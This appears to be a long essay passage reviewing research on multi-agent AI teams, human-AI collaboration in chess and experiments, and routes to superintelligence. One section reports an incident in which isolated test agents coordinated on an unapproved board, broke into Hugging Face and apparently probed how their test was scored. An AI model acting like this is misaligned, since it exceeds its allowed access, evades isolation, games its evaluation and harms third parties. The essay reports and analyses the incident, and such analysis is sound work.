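Kim and colleagues also propose, as a rule of thumb, that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. This is plausible, since a team must spend effort coordinating on every task but can only gain on those the single agent would have failed. The evidence for the exact threshold is weak. Yang and Shi (2026) point out in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* that the key statistical term behind it is no longer significant after a standard correction for related data points.

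Yang and Shi then tested the rule in about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations. They used a team of three agents: a lead agent, a database agent and a policy adviser. The agents shared a fixed limit on how much text they could write. The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. Across the 12 comparisons in the main analysis, it averaged 28 percentage points lower. It also did worse in the two cases where the rule predicted it would do better. However, the lead agent had to plan without seeing descriptions of the database tools, so a better-designed team might lose by less.

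### One agent with the same budget

A team of agents that vote on an answer is the easiest kind to build. Since the voters never communicate, researchers often treat the team as a single agent that answers several times. This makes voting a good baseline, because if debate does no better than a vote, the agents gain nothing from talking.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, applied this test to nine published studies. In one of them, by Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, and a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time. A vote on the five agents' first answers, given before they had read each other's, was right 74.7% of the time. The debate therefore made the result about three points worse than the vote and used more computation.

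In 474 comparisons, teams of AI agents scored 4.2 points lower on average than single agents that were run repeatedly or given a matching budget, and the teams did no better in 74% of cases. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these averages don't represent all research on teams.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect such results. The members of a team write their messages from material that a single agent could read in full. Processing that material can't add to what it reveals about the answer, so the messages can't reveal more than the material does, and may reveal less. If a worker's summary leaves out a date, an agent that reads only the summary can't use that date. A single agent that makes perfect use of the full material therefore can't do worse than a team that relies on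 the messages.

One study gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens and tested them on questions that require several facts. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and the best team, which used debate, averaged 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 42.6% and the best team 42.3%. Teams were ahead only with 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

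Real agents don't make perfect use of what they read. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the tokens in the context with random ones, a team that worked in sequence beat the single agent. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) bases a general model on this weakness. In this model, an agent makes more mistakes as its working text fills up. A new agent starts without the accumulated text, but each handover between agents does some harm. Splitting a long task helps when the mistakes it avoids outweigh the harm from the handovers.

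The paper cites a system that completed a task of a million steps without an error by making each step a separate job. Having several agents vote on each step could make this possible. An agent that fails at one step in a thousand would make about 1,000 mistakes over a million steps. If five such agents voted on each step and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong about once in 100 million steps, and the whole task would have a 99% chance of succeeding. Someone would first have to find a way to divide the task into such small steps.

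How well a team of agents divides its work can matter more than how many agents it has. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six systems that design such teams automatically. A vote on five answers from one model usually beat these systems, often at less than a tenth of the cost. Half of the 14 teams that one system designed merely asked the same question three times and combined the answers.

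Jwalapuram and colleagues also designed a team by hand for questions about investors' profits, which required finding prices in long tables. One agent worked out the structure of the question, others fetched the prices for each investor, and others did the calculations. An ordinary program then compared the results. With GPT-5, the team reached 96.5% accuracy, compared with 57.0% for the vote, at a similar cost. This is the strongest evidence that organisation itself can make agents more capable, although here it was designed by people who understood the task.

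Other recent comparisons favour small teams or none. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team had the highest average score but cost 1.8 times as much as a single agent, and the difference in scores was not statistically significant. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight members. Eight isn't necessarily the best size, because tokens per agent don't measure the quality of the application.

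### What copies of one model can't correct

Shared errors limit how accurate a group can be, and copies of the same model share many errors. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, and other answers the rest of the time. If 101 copies vote, the right answer gets more votes than the common wrong one only about 1% of the time. Voting removes a model's random errors but reinforces its systematic ones. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) calls this limit an information ceiling, which adding copies cannot raise.

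Using different models helps, but less than one might expect. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) combined GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama to judge how real events had turned out. Each model was right about 82% of the time, so a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time if their errors were independent. The actual figure was lower because ambiguous or misleading evidence tended to cause errors in all three. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, found the same problem across 174,384 votes by 28 models, and could predict the committees' losses much better once they allowed for shared errors.

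*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves that if all the models in a group are wrong on the same 5% of questions, no method of choosing among their answers can be right more than 95% of the time. To exceed 95%, the agents have to produce answers that none of them started with, which is the main reason to let them talk to each other.

Talking can also spread errors. In a simple model of debate from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability *a* in each round, and an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability *b*. The agents' average accuracy then moves towards *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is 67% if *a* is 20% and *b* is 10%. With these values, agents that start at 50% improve to 55% after one round, while agents that start at 80% fall to 76%. *b* could fall as AI models improve, because they may become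 harder to talk out of a right answer.

In his own experiment with five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, all five agreed on a wrong answer to 16.4% of the questions after a debate. When the copies answered separately, they all gave the same wrong answer to only 2.4%. Agreement after a debate will therefore often mislead a user who treats it as confirmation.

Another of his experiments comes closer to what people wanted from networks, which was to combine knowledge that no single member has in full. Five agents had to choose the best of four candidates. All of them saw four pieces of evidence that favoured a wrong candidate. Each also saw two of six further pieces, and all six together favoured the right one.

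| Arrangement | Right answers |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% |
| Guessing | 25.0% |
| Five agents debating, each with part of the evidence | 18.2% |
| Five agents voting, each with part of the evidence | 7.7% |

Debate beat voting but was worse than guessing. Agents rarely shared evidence that only they had, and all five disclosed all their private evidence in just 6% of cases. In a smaller trial, a stronger reasoning model was always right when it had all the evidence and never right when the evidence was divided among agents. The newest models may do better, but connecting agents doesn't guarantee that they will pool what they know.

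Cemri, Pan and colleagues studied such breakdowns in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). In their first version, which *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) summarises, human experts examined five team systems on 150 tasks and identified 14 kinds of failure. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), the collection has grown to 1,642 records from seven systems. The failures fall into three groups:

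- poor design, as when agents ignore their assigned roles or needlessly repeat steps;
- misalignment between agents, as when they misunderstand each other or pursue conflicting aims;
- weak checking, which lets one agent's error pass into the next agent's work.

Clearer roles and better coordination reduced the problems but did not solve them. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' view that better models won't be enough either, because "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" if their structure is flawed. Human organisations support this view, but they have to divide their work among many people, whereas a developer whose team of agents keeps failing can go back to a single agent.

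### Whether machine intelligence will grow socially

Some researchers expect superhuman intelligence to come from societies of agents. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, claim that "the intelligence explosion is already here". They see it in people who work closely with AI, in agents that create and cooperate with other agents, and in the "society of thought" inside reasoning models. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, which Evans and colleagues regard as a debate.

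Their last example can also support the opposite conclusion. If one model can argue with itself, it gets some of the benefit of a debate without agents having to exchange messages. Their other examples show that people and agents work together in more and more ways, but not that this speeds up further improvement, as Good's intelligence explosion requires. Anthropic reports one small step in this direction, though it was a single gain, as Git was for the Linux programmers. An agent tried out a faulty tool dozens of times and rewrote its description, and other agents then finished their tasks in 40% less time.

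Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that artificial general intelligence might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills, none of which is general by itself. One agent might read medical scans while another orders tests and a third searches the research literature. Developers who test agents one at a time could miss what the agents can do together. The paper proposes letting agents trade services in closed or partly closed markets, where people could audit their transactions and track their reputations.

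A patchwork needs agents that really differ. Telling copies of one model to play different experts adds little. In one system that Jwalapuram and colleagues examined, a team with specialist roles scored 53.4%, and the same team scored 54.4% when every member had the role of a general assistant. Agents with different tools, private data or training would test the hypothesis better.

The opposing view is that stronger models will make teams unnecessary. Anthropic found that upgrading its agent from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did. Tran and Kiela also tested several generations of Google's Gemini models. Both the single agent and the team improved, but the team never consistently outperformed the single agent.

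Jwalapuram and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Their automatic teams made large gains only on very hard mathematics questions, and only with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest models they tested. Their hand-built team didn't help the older GPT-4o, which kept making mistakes in finding and calculating numbers. A stronger model needs less help with tasks that used to be hard, but it also works better in a team on tasks that are still hard. Teams will probably remain useful for work that is urgent or involves more text than one agent can handle, even if a single agent is the better choice for most questions.

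These experiments compare agents with other agents, so they provide little evidence about whether a team could outperform a large company or laboratory. *From AGI to ASI* (Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues, 2026) uses roughly that standard for superintelligence and lists large collectives of agents as one of four ways to reach it, alongside bigger models, new kinds of AI and systems that improve themselves. Testing whether collectives could reach it would require far larger groups than the three to ten agents used in most experiments.

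### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social media site for AI agents that resembles Reddit, opened on 28 January 2026. *Autoreflection* (2026) says that an agent belonging to Matt Schlicht "ostensibly" wrote the site's code. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model operate its owner's computer and online accounts.

The site's posts are poor evidence of what agents would do on their own, even though it looked like a society of machines. An agent's owner writes its instructions and can tell it what to post. Language models have also learned from huge numbers of forum discussions and stories about conscious machines, so they can produce similar conversations without any new shared purpose. *Autoreflection* raises a related doubt about another site, where agents publish papers. The participants discussing that site's most popular paper could have been the paper's author, the author's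 helper agents, or people pretending to be agents.

Some of the activity on Moltbook may be what Vinge called puppetry, with people controlling the agents. The site also did not give its agents a common problem to solve. Researchers could test whether open exchange makes such a population more capable by giving it difficult problems with checkable answers and comparing its results with those of the same agents working separately on the same budget. They would also have to stop the agents' owners from intervening.

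### Agents inside AI companies

Companies run large numbers of agents for their own research. Anthropic said in a September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that roughly 30,000 agents were running at once on its main internal research platform. If that many ran around the clock, they would work as many hours a day as 90,000 people on eight-hour shifts, although an hour of an agent's work may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's.

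Thirty thousand agents form about 450 million possible pairs, far too many for each agent to coordinate with every other, and many may be doing unrelated jobs for different researchers, so they are not necessarily one team. The population matters more for Good's argument than for the idea of a group mind, because its work can include building better AI. Using its own models to make the ratings, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Even if accurate, these estimates measure how much of the work Claude led, not how much faster the research went.

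### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks worked together in a way that nobody had planned and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack.

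That is roughly 58 messages or files per agent. With a shared board, the agents didn't have to maintain 719,400 separate links between pairs. The agents shared the work unevenly, since about 500 of them used the same environment without taking part in the attack.

The incident is much better evidence of collective action by machines than the Mirai botnet, which only followed its operators' commands. OpenAI had given the agents a test to pass but had not told them to attack another company, so they chose their own means, which partly meets the criteria for a group agent. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

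METR's figures don't show that the group was more capable than its best member. To test this, researchers would have to give one agent the group's total budget in a sealed copy of the test. The figures do suggest that similarity between agents can help a group act even when it makes the group worse at correcting itself. Agents built on the same model are likely to interpret a message the same way and find the same plan reasonable, so they may need little persuasion to cooperate. For the same reason, they may be less likely to notice that the plan is wrong.

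## Whether people and AI together outperform either alone

Vinge hoped that with intelligence amplification, people would remain part of whatever became superhuman. In his 2005 talk, he suggested that amplified researchers might keep up as events approached a runaway, which would allow some thought and control. This requires people to keep contributing something as the machines improve.

The usual test is human-AI synergy, in which a person and an AI together outperform whichever of them does better alone. Outperforming the unaided person is easier, but it is no reason to keep the person on the team, because the AI might do even better alone.

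### Human-computer chess

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that play better than they do. In 1993 Vinge noted that programs could already beat almost everyone, and asked how much work had gone into helping a person use that power to play even better. He thought that allowing human-computer teams into tournaments could encourage research on amplifying human intelligence, as allowing computers had encouraged research on AI. Garry Kasparov tried the idea in a match against Veselin Topalov in June 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue. Each player used a computer, and they drew 3–3.

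Freestyle chess tournaments, which became popular in 2005, let players use any programs, computers and human helpers they liked. Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first big one. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), some grandmasters in the event were rated 1,000 points above them. Without computers, a player rated that far below an opponent would expect to score about one point in 300 games.

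Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked no more than three candidate moves, divided the analysis between them and compared different programs' evaluations on three ordinary computers. They knew how each program tended to evaluate certain kinds of position, and Stephen had tried out one of their openings in hundreds of online games. In the third game of the final, they rejected a pawn move that almost every program recommended. They moved their queen instead, to make their opponent misplace his queen, and won.

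The opponent in that final was a grandmaster who also had computers and a strong human partner. The result shows that a good method can make up for a huge difference in chess skill, but it is weak evidence on whether people improved on the programs. To study that question, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a stronger program from 2013 to judge 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 and about as many by computers playing alone, in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. Freestyle players had 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the stronger program's choice of move, but their errors were slightly larger on average than the computers'. The human contribution was fairly small even in freestyle's best years.

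### When the human stopped helping

*What are humans still good for?*, a 2013 post on the economist Tyler Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, considered how long people could keep adding to the play of chess programs. It said a person could help by steering the search towards promising moves, asking for a closer look where programs disagreed, managing the clock and preparing traps in the opening. Most of these become harder as programs improve. Some players already believed that people added nothing in games of ninety minutes a side, though they still did when each move could take a day.

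A tournament the following year came close to a direct test, because human-computer teams and unaided programs played in the same event, with ninety minutes a side and fifteen extra seconds per move. The organiser's report, *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014), gives the results after 18 of the 29 rounds. In 96 games against unaided programs, the teams had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13. Evenly matched sides would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the people helped. Twenty of the 24 wins came with white. The teams scored less than half the points with black, and Nickel concluded that their edge almost vanished unless they gained an advantage in the opening.

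One game between two teams shows that a person could still make the difference by comparing chess programs and knowing which one to trust. Erdogan Günes had a winning queen check, but several programs rated it as no better than a draw. He trusted them and exchanged pieces into an equal ending. His opponent had meanwhile noticed that another program, Komodo, was analysing the check, and realised how strong the move was. In a later test, the popular program Houdini took 80 minutes to rank the check first, whereas Stockfish took three.

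A team led by Anson Williams won the 2014 Freestyle Battle with 20.5 points out of 29, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). Three years later, a program won a similar tournament and the best human-computer team came third. This is only one event, and the entrants had unequal hardware, but the result fits the trend.

In correspondence chess, where a player may think about one move for days, so many games now end in draws that the results don't show what, if anything, the person adds. Figures from CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, show that 75% of games in the 25th world championship final were drawn, compared with 93% in the 30th. In the 32nd, 17 of 136 games had a winner, and one player lost 13 of those. Its champion, Jon Edwards, had only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error, as he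 wrote in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*.

Edwards still maintains in *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023) that he made a difference, because his new opening moves and long manoeuvres were his own ideas, which he then checked by computer. He may be right, since programs of the time were weak at plans that unfold over dozens of moves. But his results can't confirm that he made a difference, because a program playing alone might have drawn nearly all the same games.

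When people stopped improving a computer's chess play depends on the length of the game. They had stopped helping in very fast games well before 2013, and probably stopped in games with ninety minutes per player between about 2014 and 2017. Whether they still help in correspondence games is an open question, but they could now add very little at most.

### Knowing when to overrule

A person who always plays the computer's move does exactly as well as the computer, so any gain or loss has to come from overruling it. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions and a person checks every answer. The person corrects half of the AI's mistakes but changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones.

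| AI's error rate | Mistakes corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 40 | +60 |
| 10% | 50 | 45 | +5 |
| 4% | 20 | 48 | −28 |
| 2% | 10 | 49 | −39 |

The person checks equally well in every row. Checking becomes harmful as the AI improves because there are fewer mistakes to find and more right answers to spoil. At an AI error rate of 2%, the person could spoil at most 10 of the 980 right answers before checking did more harm than good, and even a perfect checker could correct only 20 answers. In practice, the remaining mistakes will often be harder to spot too. Checking may still be worthwhile if the AI's mistakes are much more serious than the checker's. In the last row, they would have to be about five times as serious.

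*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of experiments on people working with AI, describes one that used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in each. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so the AI would have done better without them. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

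Freestyle chess is an exception. Cramton and Stephen were much weaker players than their programs, but they had studied how the programs went wrong. Such knowledge can substitute for skill at the task, though it goes out of date with each new version of the program.

### What the experiments add up to

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each difference in performance in standard deviations, to put measures such as diagnostic accuracy and essay quality on one scale. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone.

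The averages combine two opposite results. When the person was better alone, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better alone, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. AI has improved a great deal since 2023, so it will have become better alone at more tasks.

The type of task mattered too. When people had to choose among fixed options, the combination lost 0.27. When they had to create something, such as a text or an image, it gained 0.19. The difference between the two types of task was statistically significant, but the gain on creative tasks was not, and it was based on only 34 results. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work may suit a partnership because a person can provide the idea while the AI fills in the routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person made the final choice.

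These experiments are dated because few of them used language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). AI agents did nearly all the work of finding the papers and extracting the numbers, and will keep adding new papers. By 26 October 2026, the analysis included 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with generative AI did 0.53 better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone. This pattern is much the same as in the earlier experiments.

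Only 171 of the 1,955 results, or about 9%, come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The rest can show that AI helps people, but not whether people help AI. The loss shrinks to 0.20 without the eight most unusual experiments. The true loss may be a little smaller still, because the benchmark is whichever side scored higher, and that side may have scored higher partly by luck.

Vaccaro and colleagues accepted only peer-reviewed papers, which take months or years to appear, so even with the newer models included, the average describes AI systems weaker than those people use today. The agents' errors are another concern. A second AI, from a different company, checked a sample of 30 decisions the agents had made about whether to include a paper after reading it in full, and agreed with 83% of them.

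The most hopeful finding is that combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This avoids much of the problem in the table above, since the person doesn't have to accept or reject every answer the AI gives. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments with a division of labour may have differed in other ways. By 2024 they had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance.

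### AI as a teammate

Most of these experiments pair one person with one AI, but Vinge expected groups to benefit too. In 2025 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues reported an experiment in which staff at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble developed new product ideas for their own parts of the business. Some worked alone and others in pairs, and half of each group had help from a language model. People working alone with the AI produced ideas about as good as those of pairs without it. Pairs with the AI were the most likely to produce ideas that ranked among the very best.

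The AI also made the two professions' proposals more alike. Researchers working without it tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff tended to propose marketable ones, but both groups made more balanced proposals when they used it. This resembles what Vinge wanted from networks, since each person gained some access to knowledge they would otherwise have needed from a colleague.

The same result poses a problem for the idea of a group mind, because if an AI can do most of what a second person does, a company may use fewer people rather than build better teams. The experiment also didn't test the AI alone, so it can't show whether the staff improved on what the AI would have proposed.

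Harang Ju and Sinan Aral paired people at random with either another person or an AI agent, and had each pair make advertisements for a think tank in a shared workspace. People with an AI partner spent less of their effort on social messages and produced more per person. Their text was better but their images were worse. When the researchers ran the advertisements online, those from the two kinds of pair performed about equally well, so the AI was a substitute for a human partner. Combining text from the human-AI pairs with images from the human pairs might have beaten both, which again suggests dividing the work.

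### AI as a mediator

The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind described in 2024, uses AI to help a group agree. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who wrote about how people can reach agreement through fair discussion. Each member of a small group first writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predictions as votes in a simulated election and shows the group the winning statement. The members then criticise the statement, and the system uses their comments to revise it.

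Participants usually preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements also took account of minority views, not only the majority's. The human mediators were ordinary participants, though, so the comparison doesn't show that the AI is better than a professional mediator.

Of these experiments, the Habermas Machine comes closest to Vinge's modern rules of order, because the machine organises the discussion and the people supply its content. It could be used with far more groups than there are skilled mediators. But it is better suited to deciding what people want than to finding out what is true, because a system that rewards agreement could help a group agree on a false answer to a factual question.

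### More alike

If everyone consults the same AI, people's ideas may become more similar even as each person's work improves. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found both effects in a study published in 2024, in which some people wrote short stories without help and others could ask a language model for one or more story ideas. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative, and the less creative writers benefited most, but those stories were more similar to each other.

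Consulting the same AI can make each person in a group more accurate but the group's average less accurate, because it makes their errors more correlated. Suppose many people estimate a quantity, each person's error has a variance of 1, and any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the group's average is then about 0.2. If the AI halves each person's variance to 0.5 but raises the correlation to 0.8, the variance of the average rises to about 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4.

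These numbers are only an illustration, and a good enough AI would improve the group as well. If it cut each person's variance to 0.1, the group's variance would fall to 0.08 despite the higher correlation. People could also preserve variety by writing down their own answers before consulting the AI, or by using different models. But individuals have little reason to do this, because consulting the AI first gives them a better answer, while the whole group shares the loss of variety.

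### Goals, judgement and legitimacy

Defenders of partnership reply that such experiments leave out people's main contribution, which is to choose the question and decide what counts as a good answer, because the researcher has already done both. The rules of chess fix the goal completely, but in a hospital or a government someone has to decide which risks are acceptable and whose interests come first. No AI can judge this more accurately than the people affected, at least where the disagreement is about values rather than facts.

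People may also be needed for legitimacy. A defendant may reasonably want a human judge even if an AI would make fewer mistakes, and a law gets part of its authority from the people who voted for it. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation, it makes sense to ask only whether AI improves on the person alone.

This reply is a good argument for keeping people in charge, but it doesn't support the claim that the partnership is more intelligent. A board that chooses a goal and leaves the rest to an AI hasn't become better at solving problems. As in Vinge's networks, the board's control also depends on understanding the results. If only the AI can work out what each of two plans for a power grid would do, the board has to rely on the AI's descriptions to choose between them.

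### Testing for a lasting advantage

A good experiment would compare experts alone, an AI alone and the two together on the same problems. The AI working alone would need the same total amount of computation as the AI in the partnership, and should be able to try a problem several times or use other models. Otherwise a person might seem to add insight when they had only asked the AI to try again. The experts should have months of practice with the AI, since the amateurs who won at freestyle chess owed their success to such practice. Judges would grade any answers that a computer couldn't check, without knowing which group had produced them.

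Researchers would then have to repeat the experiment with each new generation of AI. One positive result would show synergy, as the bird pictures did, but chess suggests that such an advantage can disappear within a decade or so. If the gain from adding people stayed the same over several generations while the AI alone kept improving, people would be contributing something that better AI doesn't replace. A gain that shrank each time would mean that people were correcting mistakes that newer AI makes less often.

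Chess could provide an inexpensive first test. According to The Spectator, the main championship for chess programs starts its games from risky, unbalanced positions to avoid endless draws. Organisers could use the same positions for matches between a program playing alone and an expert using the same program on an identical computer, with each side playing every position once as white and once as black. They could run the matches at an hour a game, a day a move and a week a move, and see whether the expert scores more than half the points at any of these speeds.

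## Which routes are fastest and which are safest

How long people can keep up with AI depends on how quickly each route to superhuman intelligence improves. AI is improving much faster than biology or human institutions can, but the fastest route isn't necessarily the safest. As before, enhanced people count as superhuman only if they outdo the most intelligent individuals who have ever lived, and networks and AI systems only if they outdo the best existing organisations.

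### The routes side by side

A round of improvement lasts as long as one set of gains takes to help produce the next. For selected or edited embryos, that is about a human generation, or 25 to 30 years. Iterated embryo selection would fit many cycles of selection into one generation, but the resulting children would still have to grow up before they could do research that led to further gains.

| Route | Time per round | Number of minds | Speed of communication | Ceiling on a single mind | Do gains feed back? |
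|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Months | As many copies as the computers can run | A long manual in seconds | Unknown | Yes, since models already do some AI research |
| Selected or edited embryos | 25–30 years | Only people not yet born | About 150 spoken words a minute | One brain, perhaps well above today's best | Yes, once the children become researchers |
| Enhanced adults | Unknown, since no method works yet | Possibly billions, treated one at a time | As above | One brain whose connections have already formed | Yes, sooner than with children |
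| People with computers | Months to years, for better tools | Billions | Limited by reading and speech | An ordinary brain with better tools | Yes, but mostly through the machines |
| Networks of people | Months to years, for new software or rules | About eight billion | Limited by reading and speech | An ordinary brain | Occasionally, as with Git |
| Digital Gaia | Years, as people replace devices | 21 billion devices, most of them very simple | Fast between neighbours, slow over many hops | A tiny processor | No sign of it yet |

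The figure for AI comes from measurements of what models can do. METR rates tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, then measures the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it reported that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put the doubling time at roughly four months. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, a length the best models had reached by May.

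The ranking doesn't depend on the exact rate. Even if task length doubled only every 40 months, ten times Anthropic's figure, it would double seven and a half times in a 25-year generation, growing about 180-fold. Nobody can convert that growth into IQ points, so the comparison covers the pace of improvement, not its size.

Whether the pace will last is more doubtful. *FAQ*, a 2026 reply to the objection that AI will arrive too soon for genetic enhancement to help, argues that models do well mainly where people have supplied plenty of examples. It also predicts that AI will do little for the most important research, because writing code doesn't limit that research. OpenAI's mathematical results count against the first point, since nobody had written those proofs for a model to copy, though many of the results remain unconfirmed. The second point is harder to dismiss, since Anthropic's estimates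 of Claude's share of the company's AI research don't measure speed.

AI also has more room to improve. *Superintelligence 5* lists Bostrom's reasons for thinking so: computer components work about ten million times faster than neurons and can communicate about two million times faster, and a machine doesn't have to fit inside a skull. Developers can copy a program or edit it without destroying the original.

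Enhanced people could in principle set off Good's intelligence explosion by finding the next enhancement. A comment in *SRG 4*, the reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter on biology and networks, suggests this might fail because being smarter than everyone else doesn't guarantee that someone can produce a mind better than their own. For example, a wasp far more intelligent than any other wasp still couldn't build a simple computer.

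### Bostrom's ranking

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought AI would probably be the first route to reach superhuman intelligence. Its main rival was whole brain emulation, in which engineers scan a brain in fine detail and run a copy of it on a computer. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014), he wrote that emulation requires very advanced technology but no theoretical breakthrough. But he expected that AI developers would learn enough about brains from partial success at emulation to reach superhuman intelligence first.

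He thought biological enhancement was clearly feasible but slow, and would lead at best to a weak form of superintelligence. Better networks and organisations would make a difference sooner, though probably on a narrower range of problems. He expected both to matter mainly by speeding up other research, including AI.

Brain-computer interfaces came last. According to *SRG 4*, Bostrom's reasons were that surgery is risky, that eyes and ears are hard to improve on, and that the brain's own processing is probably the bottleneck. A faster connection doesn't help someone who already receives more information than they can make sense of. People also couldn't simply download each other's thoughts, because each brain represents ideas in its own way.

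Twelve years later, the ranking has held up well. Companies sell embryo selection, but the gains are only a few IQ points, and nobody has yet grown the human eggs that repeated selection would need.

### What became of Vinge's easier road

In 1993 Vinge thought amplification was very likely a much easier road than pure AI, but by 2010 he had concluded that in this context "biological life doesn't have legs". The two views are compatible, because a route that is easier to start on may not lead as far. In *Who's Afraid of First Movers?*, a talk at the Singularity Summit, Vinge (2012) repeated the remark about biology but gave humans plus the Internet a good chance of becoming the first superhuman intelligence, because seven billion people were already available.

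Amplification did start first, as people worldwide began working with search engines and shared documents. Vinge expected AI to be harder because he assumed that engineers would have to understand human minds before they could build anything equivalent. That turned out to be wrong, as the developers of language models skipped that step and trained their systems on what people had written. Much of that writing was online, so the network of people and computers contributed more to AI, the competing route, than to becoming a superhuman mind itself.

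People also contribute less to human-AI teams than they used to. In most forms of chess, they no longer improve a computer's play, and in experiments where the AI outperforms the person, combining the two usually gives worse results than using the AI alone.

### The case for starting with people

The main safety argument for human-based routes is that people already have human values. Someone with an IQ of 180 would have much the same emotions as everyone else and would know what it is like to be hurt or to love a child. Developers can train an AI to describe such feelings, but they can't yet be sure what it would do with much greater power.

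A slower transition would also leave more time to correct mistakes. In his 2005 talk, Vinge contrasted a soft takeoff, which takes years, with a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. He saw many reasons to be hopeful about a soft takeoff but found it very hard to be optimistic about a hard one. Enhanced children would arrive gradually, so schools, courts and governments could adapt.

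Amplifying human intelligence through computers might be more sudden, and in 2010 Vinge doubted that an abrupt version would be especially safe. The roboticist Hans Moravec had told him in 1982 that someone who improved along with the hardware would find the change smooth and intelligible, and that he himself intended to "ride that curve". But people who didn't improve might find Moravec as hard to understand as an AI.

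Some alternatives to AI do not keep people at the centre. Vinge said in 2012 that Digital Gaia scared him most. Once software controls ordinary objects, people can manipulate it for gain, and he feared that physical reality would become about as stable as the financial markets.

### Stopping AI until enhanced people can solve alignment

Some researchers want to use enhancement to make AI safe. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes that the world first stop developing more capable AI. Enhanced researchers would then spend years or decades on alignment, which means making an AI reliably pursue the goals people want it to have.

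Yudkowsky and Soares think that alignment is solvable but that today's researchers can't tell a real solution from one that only seems right, much as alchemists wrongly believed they were close to making gold. Yudkowsky and Soares believe a mistake with a superhuman AI would kill everyone, so nobody could learn from it. They also reject giving the problem to AI, because an AI able to solve it would already be dangerous and people couldn't check its answer. They hope that researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein would notice their own errors without an experiment to expose them.

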